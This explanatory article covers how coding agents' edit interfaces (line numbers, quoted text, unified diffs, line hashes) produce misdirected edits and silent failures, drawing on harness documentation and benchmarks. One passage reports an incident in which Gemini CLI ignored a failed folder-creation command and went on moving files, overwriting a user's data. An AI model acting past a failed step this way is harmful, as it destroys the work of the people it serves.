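# How the design of an agent's action interface shapes its errors and its safety

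## What an action interface is, and how an action can miss its target

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands, which may edit files, click buttons, send messages or move a robot arm. The model itself only produces output such as text, so it acts on the world through an action interface, which consists of the commands the agent can issue, the form they take and the feedback they return. Two agents with the same model can make different mistakes because their action interfaces differ. For example, one may change a line of a program by giving the line's number, while the other does so by quoting the line.

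Most of these mistakes are mundane, such as an edit one line too low or a click on the button next to the right one. They matter because agents now carry out long tasks with nobody watching each step, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses the word to cover the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of what the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt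 and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model answers the user.

Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents a file-editing tool that developers can give to Claude models. In one example, a user reports a syntax error in primes.py. The model issues a command to view the file, and the harness returns the text with numbered lines. Line 19 is missing its closing colon. The model then issues a replace command whose arguments are the file's path, the faulty text, and the same text with a colon at the end. The harness reports that it replaced text at exactly one location, and the model explains the fix to the user.

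Before a command can replace the faulty text, a piece of code called the resolver has to find that text in the file. A resolver either turns a reference into one concrete target or rejects the reference. Anthropic prints a sample resolver of about a dozen lines that counts how often the quoted text occurs in the file. It writes to the file only if the count is exactly one. If there are no matches, it returns an error, and if there are two or more, it returns an error with the number of matches.

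The model works from what the harness last put in its prompt. If a person, another program or the agent itself has changed a file since then, the model is acting on an outdated version. Such a change between observation and action is called drift, and it causes many of the misses that an interface can either catch or let through.

The nearest established phrase to "action interface" is "agent-computer interface". *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for the commands a coding agent uses and the format of the feedback it gets from the computer, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* used the phrase later that year. "Action interface" is broader because it also covers robots.

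### Three ways of naming a target

A command has up to three parts. The operation is what to do, the target reference is what to do it to, and the new value is what to put there. In the primes.py example, the operation is "replace", the target reference is the file path together with the faulty text, and the new value is the corrected text. A click has an operation and a target but no new value.

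A positional reference names a target by where it is, as in "Give this to the patient in room 12." If staff move that patient and put another in the room, nothing in the instruction would alert the nurse to the change. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, requires staff to use at least two patient identifiers when giving medication, and it does not accept a room number as one of them.

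A content-anchored reference identifies a target by quoting its content. For example, someone dictating corrections over the phone might say "change the sentence that begins 'We regret'". The listener can use the quotation both to find the sentence and to check that it is the right one. They will say so if no sentence begins that way, and ask which one is meant if two do.

A structured reference identifies a target by its name or its place in some structure. On a paper form, "Fill in the box marked 'date of birth'" is a structured reference, and it still works if a redesign moves the box to another page. The equivalents in software are a function's name, a labelled button or a customer's record number.

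An action that identifies its target by a quotation or a name can still miss. The quoted sentence may survive only in a second copy that nobody meant to change, and two functions in a program may share a name. But the resolver can at least check whether the quoted text or the name exists. With a line number, it can check little more than whether the file is long enough.

The editor that Yang and colleagues built takes positional references. The command `edit 404:407`, followed by new text, replaces lines 404 to 407 of the open file. Playwright, a common tool for web pages, lets a program operate a browser. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes how the agent receives a snapshot, which lists the page's elements and gives each a short identifier. On the sample page, a to-do list, two checkboxes are both named "Toggle Todo" but have different identifiers, e10 for the one beside "Buy groceries" and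 e14 for the one beside "Water flowers". If the agent uses an identifier that is no longer in the current list, the tool returns an error and suggests taking a new snapshot.

| Command | Operation | Target reference | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `edit` (Yang and colleagues) | replace | two line numbers in the open file (positional) | replacement lines |
| `str_replace` (Anthropic) | replace | file path (structured) and old text (content-anchored) | new text |
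| `insert` (Anthropic) | insert | file path (structured) and line number (positional) | text to add |
| `browser_click` (Playwright) | click | element identifier (structured) | none |

As the table shows, real interfaces combine different ways of naming a target. Anthropic's tool uses quoted text to replace a passage and a line number to insert one, so an agent can use both methods on the same file. Playwright also has mouse commands that take screen coordinates. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* recommends them only where element identifiers are unavailable, as on maps, drawing canvases and custom controls with no accessible description. It therefore makes more sense to classify each command by how it names its target than to classify whole products.

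Part of a target reference can also be outside the command. `edit 404:407` applies to whichever file is open, so an agent that has lost track of the open file can edit the wrong one even with correct line numbers. Anthropic had a similar problem while building a coding agent whose tools accepted relative file paths, which start from the current folder. The model made mistakes with these paths after the agent had moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the tools to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. People make similar mistakes, which the psychologist Donald Norman calls mode errors. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) mentions an experimental text editor in which a user who typed the word "edit" as ordinary text, while the program was expecting commands, destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage.

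### Success, clean failure and silent failure

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), a study of checks that run just before an agent's action takes effect, defines three possible outcomes of a command. The action is a success if it has the effect it should have. It is a clean failure if the agent is told that the harness refused the action or that the action had no effect. It is a silent failure if the action takes effect, the effect differs from the one it should have had, and no error appears.

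Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to rewrite lines 40 to 52. Before the edit is applied, somebody adds a line near the top, shifting everything below it down by one. An edit by line number now overwrites the old line 39, leaves the old line 52 in place, and reports success. If the agent had quoted the old text instead, the resolver would have found the passage in its new place, or returned an error if somebody had rewritten the passage in the meantime. Althoubi concludes that whether a check can catch the mistake beforehand depends on how the action is represented, not on the model. No resolver can use information that the command leaves out, but the conclusion is a little too strong because the resolver matters too. If it accepts the first of several matches, it can edit the wrong passage even when the command quotes the text.

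An error message is often safer than a report of success, because the agent can respond to an error by reading the file again and retrying, which wastes only a step. After a silent failure, the agent has no reason to correct anything and builds further work on the wrong state. Self-repair methods and automatic rollback both start from an observed error, so a silent failure doesn't trigger them. Tests catch the damage only if they cover the damaged part, and a human reviewer cannot inspect every action of a fast agent. This is a reason for resolvers to refuse when in doubt, but only up to a point. A resolver that refused everything would never cause a silent failure but would be useless, so Althoubi measures safety separately from the share of correct actions that still get through.

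An error also helps only if the agent notices it. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reports losing his files to Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, in July 2025. After a command to create a folder failed, the agent carried on as though the folder existed and tried to move the files into it one by one, which overwrote all but one of them. Many systems treat a missing destination folder as a new file name, which would explain the loss, because each file would have taken the folder's name and replaced the file before it. The damage came from the moves, which the computer carried out exactly as written.

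The terms "misdirected action" and "silent failure" overlap but have different meanings. A misdirected action takes effect on something other than the intended target, whether or not anyone finds out. In the editor from Yang and colleagues, a syntax checker examines each edit, and the harness discards edits that introduce certain errors and asks the agent to try again. A misplaced edit that breaks the program's syntax therefore ends as a clean failure, while one that leaves the code valid goes through.

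Counting silent failures requires knowing T in advance. Althoubi did this by constructing the correct result of every test edit before running it. In ordinary use nobody has written down the correct result, so a developer can easily count an agent's error messages but not its silent failures.

### Wrong target or wrong decision

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the agent refunds a different customer with the same surname. The agent has misdirected its action. If it had instead closed the account of the customer who asked, it would have acted on the right target but made the wrong decision.

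Research on human error makes nearly the same distinction. Norman defines a slip as an action the person did not intend, and excludes faulty goals and decisions. Some slips come from specifying the act too vaguely, as when a person throws a soiled shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, or puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason calls it a "mistake" when the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate. In one of his examples of a slip, a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. The target is right and the new value is wrong, so not every slip is a misdirected action.

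Norman's explanation of slips in terms of mental schemas may not apply to language models, but Reason's practical lesson carries over more easily. He argues that we cannot do much about human fallibility but can arrange working conditions so that errors become rarer and easier to recover from. The action interface is a large part of an agent's working conditions, and it mainly affects misdirected actions. A resolver can check that a quoted passage occurs exactly once, but not whether changing it is a good idea. Althoubi describes the same limit for pre-action checks in general, since a valid command with a harmful effect passes them.

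Interfaces affect decisions too, which is why the word "mainly" is there. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents six sets of tools with roughly the same underlying capabilities, and ran three models ten times each on 65 real software issues. Each model solved a broadly similar share of the issues whichever tools it had. But when the agents could search the code with plain-language queries, they reached over 11% more of the plausibly relevant files, and what an agent has read presumably affects what it decides to do.

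Adding small dedicated tools for searching, viewing and editing to a plain command line also made all three models more consistent. The weakest model's estimated chance of solving an issue nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, while the stronger models gained at most about three percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models suffer more from small execution mistakes that accumulate over an attempt. This fits the idea that a better interface prevents slips, but that idea remains only plausible here because they measured issues solved, consistency, exploration and cost, and did not count misdirected actions.

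Three questions apply to any action interface, whether it serves a code editor or a robot arm: where its actions go wrong, whether anyone can undo the wrong ones and how much effort that takes, and whether a reviewer can later reconstruct what the agent acted on and what changed. The answers can differ even for two commands that have the same effect on a file. A log entry with two line numbers and some new text means little without a copy of the file as it was just before the edit. The log entry for a quoted edit includes the text it replaced, so a reviewer can read that text and anyone can restore it.

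## How a code edit finds its place: line numbers, quoted text and line hashes

Coding agents edit files in a handful of formats, and each format needs its own kind of resolver. A small settings file is enough to show how the resolvers work and where they go wrong:

```
1  [staging]
2  host = db-a
3  keep_days = 30
4  [production]
5  host = db-b
6  keep_days = 30
```

The first section configures the test system (staging), and the second configures the live one (production). `keep_days` sets how long each system keeps its backups. An agent has read the file and needs to raise the production value on line 6 from 30 to 90. Lines 3 and 6 are identical. Repeated lines are common in real code, where the same closing bracket or blank line can occur hundreds of times in one file.

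### Line numbers

A line-range resolver reads the start and end line numbers from the command, checks that those lines exist in the file, and replaces them with the new text. A command such as "replace line 6 with `keep_days = 90`" works as long as the file hasn't changed.

Suppose a colleague adds a one-line comment at the top of the file after the agent has read it. Every line moves down by one, so line 6 is now `host = db-b`, and the resolver overwrites it. The production section ends up with no host and two `keep_days` lines, but the agent gets a success message. If the colleague adds three lines instead, line 6 is the staging copy of `keep_days = 30`, and the agent changes the wrong system. This error is harder to spot because the file still looks well formed.

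An agent can cause the same drift itself by making several edits to one file. Each edit moves everything below it by the number of lines added minus the number removed, so:

new line = old line + net lines added by earlier edits above it

Suppose the agent first replaces line 2 with two lines, a host and a port. The extra line moves the production value from line 6 to line 7, so an agent that still sends "line 6" overwrites the production host. Edits below the target don't affect its number, so a harness can avoid recalculating line numbers by working upwards through the file. The tool documented in *hashline edit* checks a batch of edits against one snapshot of the file, then applies them from the bottom up.

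### Quoted text

In search and replace, the agent sends the old text and the new text. `keep_days = 30` occurs twice, so a strict resolver that requires exactly one match, like Anthropic's sample, rejects the edit. A resolver that takes the first match changes the staging value. A programmer can write that bug without noticing, because the built-in replace functions of common languages don't count matches. Given a plain string, JavaScript's `replace` changes the first occurrence, while Python's changes all of them.

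The agent can get past the refusal by quoting more. The lines `host = db-b` and `keep_days = 30` occur together only once, and quoting both still works after either insertion at the top because the quotation doesn't depend on line numbers. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of edit formats, describes a program that does this automatically to prepare training data. The program starts with the changed lines and adds one line of context above and below at a time until the passage is unique in the file. For line 6, which has nothing below it, adding the line above is enough.

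Quoting the old text turns the edit into a compare-and-set, an operation that writes a new value only if the old value is still there. Programs that share memory use it to avoid unknowingly overwriting each other's changes. The creator of the Redis database, antirez, says an edit tool needs this check because the user may be editing the same file or may have switched to another version of it, and because the model may be wrong about what a line contained.

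The check covers only the text the agent quoted. If the colleague has already changed the production value to 60, `keep_days = 30` occurs only once, in the staging section, so even the strict resolver changes the wrong line and reports success. If the quotation had included the host line, it would have matched nothing. A quotation should therefore include something that distinguishes the target from similar text, even when a shorter quotation happens to be unique. Another program can also save the file between the check and the write, because a simple edit tool performs them as separate steps, whereas in shared memory the comparison and the write are one indivisible step.

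### Approximate matches

When an edit tool locates code by exact quotation, the model has to reproduce every character of the old text, including spaces and indentation. Can Bölük (2026) notes in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* that the "not found" error caused by a mismatch has a megathread of bug reports, plus 27 separate reports.

Many resolvers therefore tolerate small differences. The one Cheng and colleagues use first looks for an exact match and, if it finds none, gradually relaxes its requirements on whitespace and blank lines. If the agent types `keep_days=30` without the spaces, such a resolver can still find the line. This tolerance is mostly harmless, but in a language like Python, indentation decides which block a line belongs to, so two lines that differ only in their leading spaces can be different targets.

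Fuzzy matching goes further and accepts the most similar passage. Suppose the colleague has moved production to a new machine, `host = db-c`, and the agent's two-line quotation still has `db-b`. The quotation now differs by one character from both the production passage and the staging passage, which has `db-a`. A resolver that breaks ties by picking the first match changes staging. An exact resolver would have returned an error, and the agent would have reread the file and seen the new host.

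When quoted text doesn't match the file, a resolver cannot tell whether the model misquoted it or a colleague changed the file. The documentation of mpatch, a tool for applying patches written by models, gives an example in which the file contains a comment that the patch leaves out. The standard patch program fails, but mpatch applies the change. That is helpful if the model forgot the comment. If a colleague added it after the model read the file, the patch is out of date, and the comment could be a warning to leave the next line alone. pi-hashline-edit, an add-on for the coding agent Pi, never moves an edit to a "close enough" line. Its documentation says that this "trades convenience for correctness". That seems the better choice for an agent working unattended, since after a refusal it usually only has to read the file again.

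### Diffs and patches

A unified diff, the format that the version-control program Git prints, combines line numbers with quoted text. For the change to line 6 it looks like this:

```
@@ -3,4 +3,4 @@
 keep_days = 30
 [production]
 host = db-b
-keep_days = 30
+keep_days = 90
```

The block is called a hunk. Its header gives the starting line number and the number of lines, both before and after the change. Lines that begin with a space are context, lines that begin with a minus are deleted, and lines that begin with a plus are added.

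GNU patch, the usual program for applying diffs, first tries the line number in the header, adjusted by any shift it found for the previous hunk. If the context and the deleted lines don't match there, it searches forwards and backwards for a place where they do. In the settings file, it finds the match one or three lines further down and makes the right change.

If patch finds no such place, it tries again with less context. The fuzz factor sets how many lines of context it may ignore at each end of the hunk. At fuzz 1 it ignores the outermost line, and at fuzz 2 the outermost two. If that fails too, by default it stops and writes the hunk to a file of rejects. In the example, fuzz 2 still leaves `host = db-b` next to the line to be deleted, so patch can't apply the change in staging. A long file with many similar sections is riskier, because the headings that distinguish the sections may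 be among the lines that patch ignores. Patch prints the offset and the fuzz it used, and a harness can pass that message to the agent.

The headers are hard for models to write because each hunk needs correct starting lines and lengths, and the second starting line must include the running total from the offset formula. For this reason, *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce reported bugs, uses search and replace instead of unified diffs.

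To measure how much line numbers matter, Cheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on several edit formats. They applied its unified diffs with a patch program that used only the line numbers and didn't check the context. Averaged over five editing benchmarks, the model solved 37.7% of tasks this way, even with numbered lines in its input. It solved 54.4% when quoted context located each change, and 57.1% when it rewrote all the code. GNU patch would probably have applied some of the misnumbered diffs correctly by searching for their context, so the comparison shows the effect of relying on line numbers but doesn't settle how good unified diffs are in general.

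### Lines tagged with a hash

Bölük and antirez each built an edit tool that checks a line's current text without requiring the agent to quote it. Both use a hash, a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and different texts usually give different ones. When the agent reads a file, the harness prints each line's hash beside it as a tag. To edit a line, the agent gives its number and tag. The resolver then computes a tag from the line's current text and refuses the edit if the two tags differ. Bölük calls his version hashline.

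Suppose lines 3 and 6 both read `keep_days = 30`, so both have the tag `7c`, and the agent sends "replace 6:7c". If the colleague inserted one line at the top, line 6 is now `host = db-b`, which has a different tag, so the resolver rejects the edit. If the colleague inserted three lines, line 6 is now the staging copy of `keep_days = 30`. Its tag is also `7c`, so the edit goes through and silently changes the wrong line.

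A changed line's new tag can also match the old one by chance. Two hexadecimal digits have 256 possible values, so if the hash spreads texts evenly, a changed line passes the check once in 256 times. With three digits, it passes once in 4,096 times. Another editor of this kind, exhash, gets 4,096 values from two characters by using 64 symbols instead of 16. If an agent sent 1,000 edits to lines that had changed since it read them, about four would pass a two-digit check. The rate of chance errors across all edits is much lower, because most edits target lines that haven't changed.

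Longer tags don't help with the three-line insertion, because identical lines have identical hashes at any length. Mixing the line number into the hash doesn't help either. A different package of the same name, jerryan's pi-hashline-edit, does this. Lines 3 and 6 then get different tags when the agent reads the file, but after the insertion line 6 again contains the same text, so its tag is unchanged. Hashing each line together with its neighbours catches this case, because the line above line 6 is now `host = db-a`. It fails only if the neighbours are identical too. pi-hashline-edit-pro gives each line a unique anchor instead of a content hash. The harness then has to keep track of which anchor belongs to which line, and the package needs a database to run.

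The two original tools also handle longer passages differently. Bölük's example replaces a range by naming its first and last lines, so the lines in between aren't checked. In antirez's format, the agent lists the tag of every line it wants to replace, which takes more output but detects a change in the middle of the passage.

### One tag for the whole file

Hashing the entire file is another way to deal with identical lines. The agent sends plain line numbers and one tag for the version of the file it read, and the resolver rejects the edit if anything in the file has changed. Both insertions into the settings file then cause a mismatch, whatever is on line 6.

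Bölük's own harness, oh-my-pi, has adopted this. In version 15.2.4, which its *Changelog* (2026) dates to 22 May, edit commands still pointed to anchors on individual lines. According to the release notes for version 15.5.13, anchors are valid only when the complete file matches. The same release lengthened the tag from three hexadecimal digits to four, so a changed file has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The program ignores differences in line endings and trailing spaces when it computes the hash, because these differences had caused needless rejections.

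The drawback is that a harmless change at the bottom of a long file invalidates an edit at the top. The documentation of the hashline package in oh-my-pi describes using a three-way merge to avoid this. The harness keeps a copy of the file as the agent saw it, applies the edit to that copy, and then merges the result with the current file. In the three-line case, the agent changed line 6 and the colleague added three lines at the top, so the merged file has both changes, with the new value on line 9. If the merge fails, the harness rejects the edit. Merging brings back some of the risk, though, because the merge program has to locate the old passage in the current file, and a lenient one can match a similar passage instead.

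A whole-file tag also lacks the protection that line tags give against edits to the wrong lines, which can happen even in a file that nobody else has touched. If the agent misreads the file and sends line 5 when it means line 6, the whole-file tag is still correct and the edit overwrites the production host. With line tags, the agent would also need to send the tag of line 5, which is unlikely if it meant line 6. Bölük himself had argued for line tags on the grounds that a model that can recall a line's arbitrary tag is probably editing the line it intends to. The release notes for version 15.5.13 also describe an automatic repair for edits whose range is off by a line at the edge, leaving a closing bracket duplicated or missing.

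A harness can check for drift without tags in the command by tracking what the agent has read. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a read-before-edit rule in its prompt and "stale-read detection" among the checks in its tools. The tool check applies whether or not the model follows the prompt rule.

| What the agent sends | File unchanged | One line added at top | Three lines added at top |
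|---|---|---|---|
| Line number | correct | overwrites production host | changes staging |
| One-line quotation, strict resolver | refused | refused | refused |
| One-line quotation, first match | changes staging | changes staging | changes staging |
| Two-line quotation | correct | correct | correct |
| Unified diff, GNU patch | correct | correct | correct |
| Line number and line tag | correct | refused | changes staging |
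| Line number and whole-file tag | correct | refused or merged | refused or merged |

### Tokens and recall

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Output tokens take longer than input tokens because a model generates them one at a time but can process many input tokens at once.

A line-number edit takes the least output, since it consists of a number and the new text. A quoted edit also repeats the old text, so an agent deleting 200 lines has to write them all out first. In the settings file, the two-line quotation and its replacement take four lines of output, while rewriting the whole file takes six. Setting the two `keep_days` values to different numbers takes two such edits, or eight lines, so rewriting the file takes less output.

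Cheng and colleagues trained models to choose between writing a diff and rewriting the full code by showing them the shorter of the two in each training example. When the diffs replaced whole blocks or functions, this method matched the accuracy of full rewriting and cut delay and cost by more than 30% on long code.

A full rewrite doesn't need to specify where in the file an edit goes, but the model has to reproduce every line that should stay and may change some by mistake. If its copy of the file is out of date, the rewrite also deletes anything a colleague has added since. Bölük reports that Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, trained a separate 70-billion-parameter model just to merge draft edits into files. Cursor nevertheless found that full rewrites worked better than diffs for files under 400 lines.

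Tagging every line makes edits shorter but adds tokens to each file the agent reads. Each of antirez's four-character tags takes about 2.5 tokens. If an agent reads 1,000 lines of ten tokens each and replaces 20 of them, it needs 200 output tokens to quote the old lines or 50 to send their tags, but the tags on all the lines it read add 2,500 input tokens. That can still be worthwhile for someone like antirez, who runs a model on his own machine, where every generated token takes time. He found edits much faster and "even more reliable", but he did not measure the saving. Using one tag for the whole file avoids nearly all of the extra input.

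Failed edits also use up tokens. In Bölük's benchmark, Grok 4 Fast's output fell by 61% with tags because it no longer got stuck in retry loops. A tag is easier to reproduce than a long quotation because the model has to recall only a few characters exactly, so it has fewer chances to get a space or a quotation mark wrong.

### What current agents use

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found exact string replacement in five: OpenHands, SWE-agent, Codex, Agentless and Moatless Tools. That count is debatable because it includes Codex's `apply_patch`, which Bölük describes as OpenAI's own kind of diff, and leaves out several agents that Rombaut describes as having similar tools. Excluding Codex, at least nine agents offer some form of editing by quoting the old text: the other four, plus OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Cline, AutoCodeRover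 and Aider.

SWE-agent's original editor used line numbers, in commands like `edit 404:407`, but the agent later switched to exact matching. Rombaut thinks the developers of these agents independently discovered that exact matching is more reliable than line numbers or unified diffs. That may be right, but he ran no performance tests, and OpenHands, SWE-agent and Agentless all use the same tool name, `str_replace_editor`, which suggests that some of them borrowed it.

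No format suits every model. Aider selects one of 13 edit formats according to the model, and OpenCode likewise chooses between string replacement and a patch format. mini-swe-agent has no edit tool, so the model edits files with shell commands and must include any check in those commands. The usual shell command for replacing text, `sed`, reports no error when it finds nothing to replace.

Rombaut's table lists no line-tag format, but his survey covers only open-source agents as they stood in early 2026. The OpenCode extension oh-my-opencode has used line tags by default since version 3.8.0 and credits oh-my-pi with the idea.

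A strict resolver helps little if its errors never reach the model. In the version of Agentless for Anthropic's models, the model calls what looks like an ordinary string-replacement tool, but every call returns "File is successfully edited", regardless of what the model sent. The harness collects the edits and applies them afterwards, so the model gets no error if its quoted text matches nothing.

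## How often code edits miss, and how often nobody is told

To count silent failures, Althoubi first established the correct result of each of 640 edits to 224 real Python files. In 23,040 trials, a program then expressed the edits in several formats, applied them and compared each result with the correct version.

In some trials the file exactly matched what the edit assumed. In the others, Althoubi simulated drift by reindenting the code, which changes only its leading spaces, or by inserting or deleting lines above the target.

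| Format | Success, no drift | Success under drift | Silent failure under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, whitespace ignored | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Fuzzy quotation | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, GNU patch at fuzz 0 and 2 | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Whole function by name | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7%, all without drift |

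Most of the remaining trials under drift were clean failures. Exact quotation produced an error in 82.4% of them and fuzzy quotation produced none, so every fuzzy edit that missed did so without an error.

The 99.1% comes from shifting the file by a single line. Almost any line-range edit then lands in the wrong place, so the more informative result is that hardly any of these edits raised an error. For exact quotation, reindentation probably caused most of the refusals, because inserting lines above a passage doesn't change the passage. A test with more shifts and less reindentation would therefore have given a figure higher than 17.6%.

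Whole-function edits went wrong even in unchanged files, because some files contained two functions with the same name and the edit modified the wrong one.

Althoubi writes that search and replace and unified diffs "never misapply silently". This holds for exact quotation and for quotation that ignores whitespace, but not for fuzzy quotation, which had a silent-failure rate of 2.3%. That rate rose to 39.3% when one edit changed several places in a file. If an edit had two parts, each with an independent 2.3% risk, only about 4.5% of such edits would fail. Althoubi attributes the higher rate to the shorter quotation in each part, which leaves less text to tell the right passage from a similar one. Exact quotation and diffs had no silent failures on these edits, and line ranges had a rate of 100%.

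The results were nearly the same on 55 edits from `requests`, a Python library for fetching web pages. On those edits, fuzzy quotation failed silently 2.5% of the time, and line ranges did so 100% of the time.

A line number can also be wrong without any drift. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) studied a format in which the model lists the line ranges to keep from the old file and writes out only the new text. Liu took correct commands for 482 edits and randomly shifted the start and end of each range by up to one line. The share that reproduced the right file fell from 100% to 15.5%. A steep fall was inevitable, since the noise leaves each number unchanged only about a third of the time. But a number that is off by one usually still points to an existing line, and the resolver then reports no error.

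### When a quotation matches twice

Althoubi's 0% silent failure rates for quotation depend on a resolver that refuses ambiguous quotations. When Althoubi reran the test with a resolver that takes the first match, the rates rose to 2.0% for exact quotation and 2.3% for quotation that ignores whitespace. The rate for line ranges was 99.1%, so the format accounts for most of the difference and the handling of ambiguous quotations for about two percentage points.

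The test may also overstate how reliable quotation is. Exact quotation succeeded in every unchanged file under the strict policy, so every test quotation was long enough to be unique. A model has to choose the length itself and may quote too little. Even when Liu automatically converted known-correct edits into search-and-replace commands, only 81–94% of them reproduced the right file, depending on the collection, because some quotations matched more than one place.

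### A guard that refuses when in doubt

Robust-Apply is Althoubi's guard for code edits. It takes the file and the text that marks the target, and works through four steps:

1. If the quoted text is shorter than a minimum size, refuse. Althoubi sets the minimum at 2, presumably counted in lines.
2. Look for an exact match, then for a match that ignores whitespace. If there is exactly one, apply the edit there.
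3. Otherwise, find the two most similar passages in the file and score their similarity to the quotation from 0 to 1. Apply the edit to the better one only if it scores at least 0.90 and beats the runner-up by at least 0.20.
4. In all other cases, refuse and report the failure to the agent.

The settings file from the last section shows why the third step needs a margin. After the move to `db-c`, the production and staging passages each differ from the agent's outdated quotation by one character out of 26, so both score about 0.96 and pass the 0.90 threshold. The guard rejects the edit because the gap between the two scores is zero.

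Robust-Apply let through one silent failure in 8,320 trials, which covered every format and kind of drift, the multi-part edits and the requests library. GNU patch ignored some context and put a change in the wrong place, so even a unified diff isn't perfectly safe. Althoubi notes that limiting the fuzz factor removes the error.

But the guard correctly applied only 51% of drifted single-part edits, against 98% for fuzzy matching. Out of 1,000 such edits, fuzzy matching silently damages about 23, while the guard refuses nearly all of the 490 or so that it doesn't apply correctly. That is roughly 20 extra refusals for each silent failure avoided. The guard is well worth using if a refusal means one more look at the file and a silent failure means an hour of debugging. It is less worthwhile if good tests would have caught the 23 anyway. The case for a guard is much stronger on multi-part edits,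 where fuzzy matching damages hundreds in every thousand.

On unchanged files, the guard does not lower the success rate of quoted edits or diffs. Its exact settings also matter little. When Althoubi varied the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 and the margin from 0.10 to 0.30, silent failures never exceeded 0.05%.

### From simulated drift to ordinary work

All of these rates are conditional on drift. For failures that drift causes, the rate a developer would see is:

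silent failures per edit = share of edits that meet drift × silent-failure rate under drift

If lines shifted between reading and editing in one of every 100 edits, line-range edits would silently damage about one file per 100 edits, and fuzzy quotation, at its pooled rate, about one per 4,000. Althoubi did not measure how often drift happens. The test also used synthetic drift, one programming language and one Linux machine, and included only nine edits written by a real model, all of them valid. It is therefore much better evidence of how formats fail under drift than of how often agents encounter it.

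The harness can also change the result for line numbers. The stale-read check in Bui's OpenDev rejects an edit if the file's modification time is more than 50 milliseconds after the agent last read it, a margin that allows for imprecise clocks. In such a harness, most of the line-range edits behind the 99.1% would have failed cleanly.

Models also get line numbers wrong in unchanged files. Cheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write minimal diffs with line numbers and no context, and it solved 14.1% of editing tasks. Printing the line numbers beside the code raised this to 31.1%, so miscounting lines caused much of the trouble. With just enough quoted text to make each location unique, the same model solved 45.7%. Larger models probably count better, but these results come from real model output, and Althoubi's test contains almost none.

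### Benchmarks with real models

Bölük compared 16 models using three edit tools: OpenAI's patch format, string replacement and his own line tags. For each task, he took a random file from React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, and introduced a small bug, such as a flipped true/false value or a swapped operator. The model received a plain-English description of the bug. Each model attempted the 180 tasks three times with each tool, and Bölük scored each attempt by comparing the final file with the original.

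Grok Code Fast 1, a model from xAI, scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with line tags. According to a page in Pi's package catalogue, 14 of 16 models did better with tags than with patches. The page includes a warning that the benchmark's author wrote one of the tools compared.

The tenfold improvement mostly reflects how badly the patch format suited some models. Grok 4 failed on 50.7% of its patches and GLM-4.7 on 46.2%. String replacement is a fairer comparison, and Bölük found that tags matched or beat it for most models, but by much smaller margins. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with tags, five percentage points above the best alternative.

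A developer who writes as nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, tried to reproduce the advantage over string replacement. This smaller test used three models and 20 tasks in each of three languages, with a single attempt at each task. Adding up the three models gives these totals:

| Language | String replacement | Line tags |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| TypeScript | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
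| Rust | 45 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Tags did clearly worse only in Python, and nwyin suggests this may be because indentation affects how Python code runs. The difference of nine tasks out of 60 is small, and the results for tags came from earlier runs, so it could be partly noise. nwyin also notes that Bölük's benchmark gave models error reports from a language server, a program that checks code while someone edits it. A model that sees its errors can retry, which may help one format more than another.

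nwyin concludes that the edit format is no longer the bottleneck. With string replacement, the best of the three models solved 54 tasks and the weakest 37, a bigger gap than any between the formats. That conclusion seems right for a choice between string replacement and tags. It doesn't extend to patches, which nwyin didn't test and which held back many of Bölük's models.

Neither Bölük's benchmark nor nwyin's measured silent damage, in which the tool reports success but changes a line that had no bug. A failed task gets the same score whether the tool refused the edit, the model's fix was wrong, or a good fix landed on the wrong line. Bölük had the original files, so he could have counted the runs with silent damage.

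### What a refused edit costs

Edits that the interface rejects are easier to count than edits that fail silently, and agents used to handle rejections badly. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent, their coding agent with a line-range editor, on 2,294 software issues using GPT-4 Turbo. In 51.7% of the runs, at least one edit failed its syntax check. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. In a sample of unsolved issues, repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the failures.

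Yang and colleagues also tested the agent with parts of the editor removed. On 300 issues, it solved 18.0% with the full editor, 15.0% without the syntax checker and 10.3% with no edit command, when it had to change files through the shell. The checker accounted for nine more solved issues, a modest number for a single comparison. Having an editor at all, even one that used line numbers, helped more. The researchers attribute this partly to feedback, because their editor shows the changed file after every edit, while shell commands often print nothing. Seeing the file also gives the agent a chance to notice a misplaced edit that the checker accepts.

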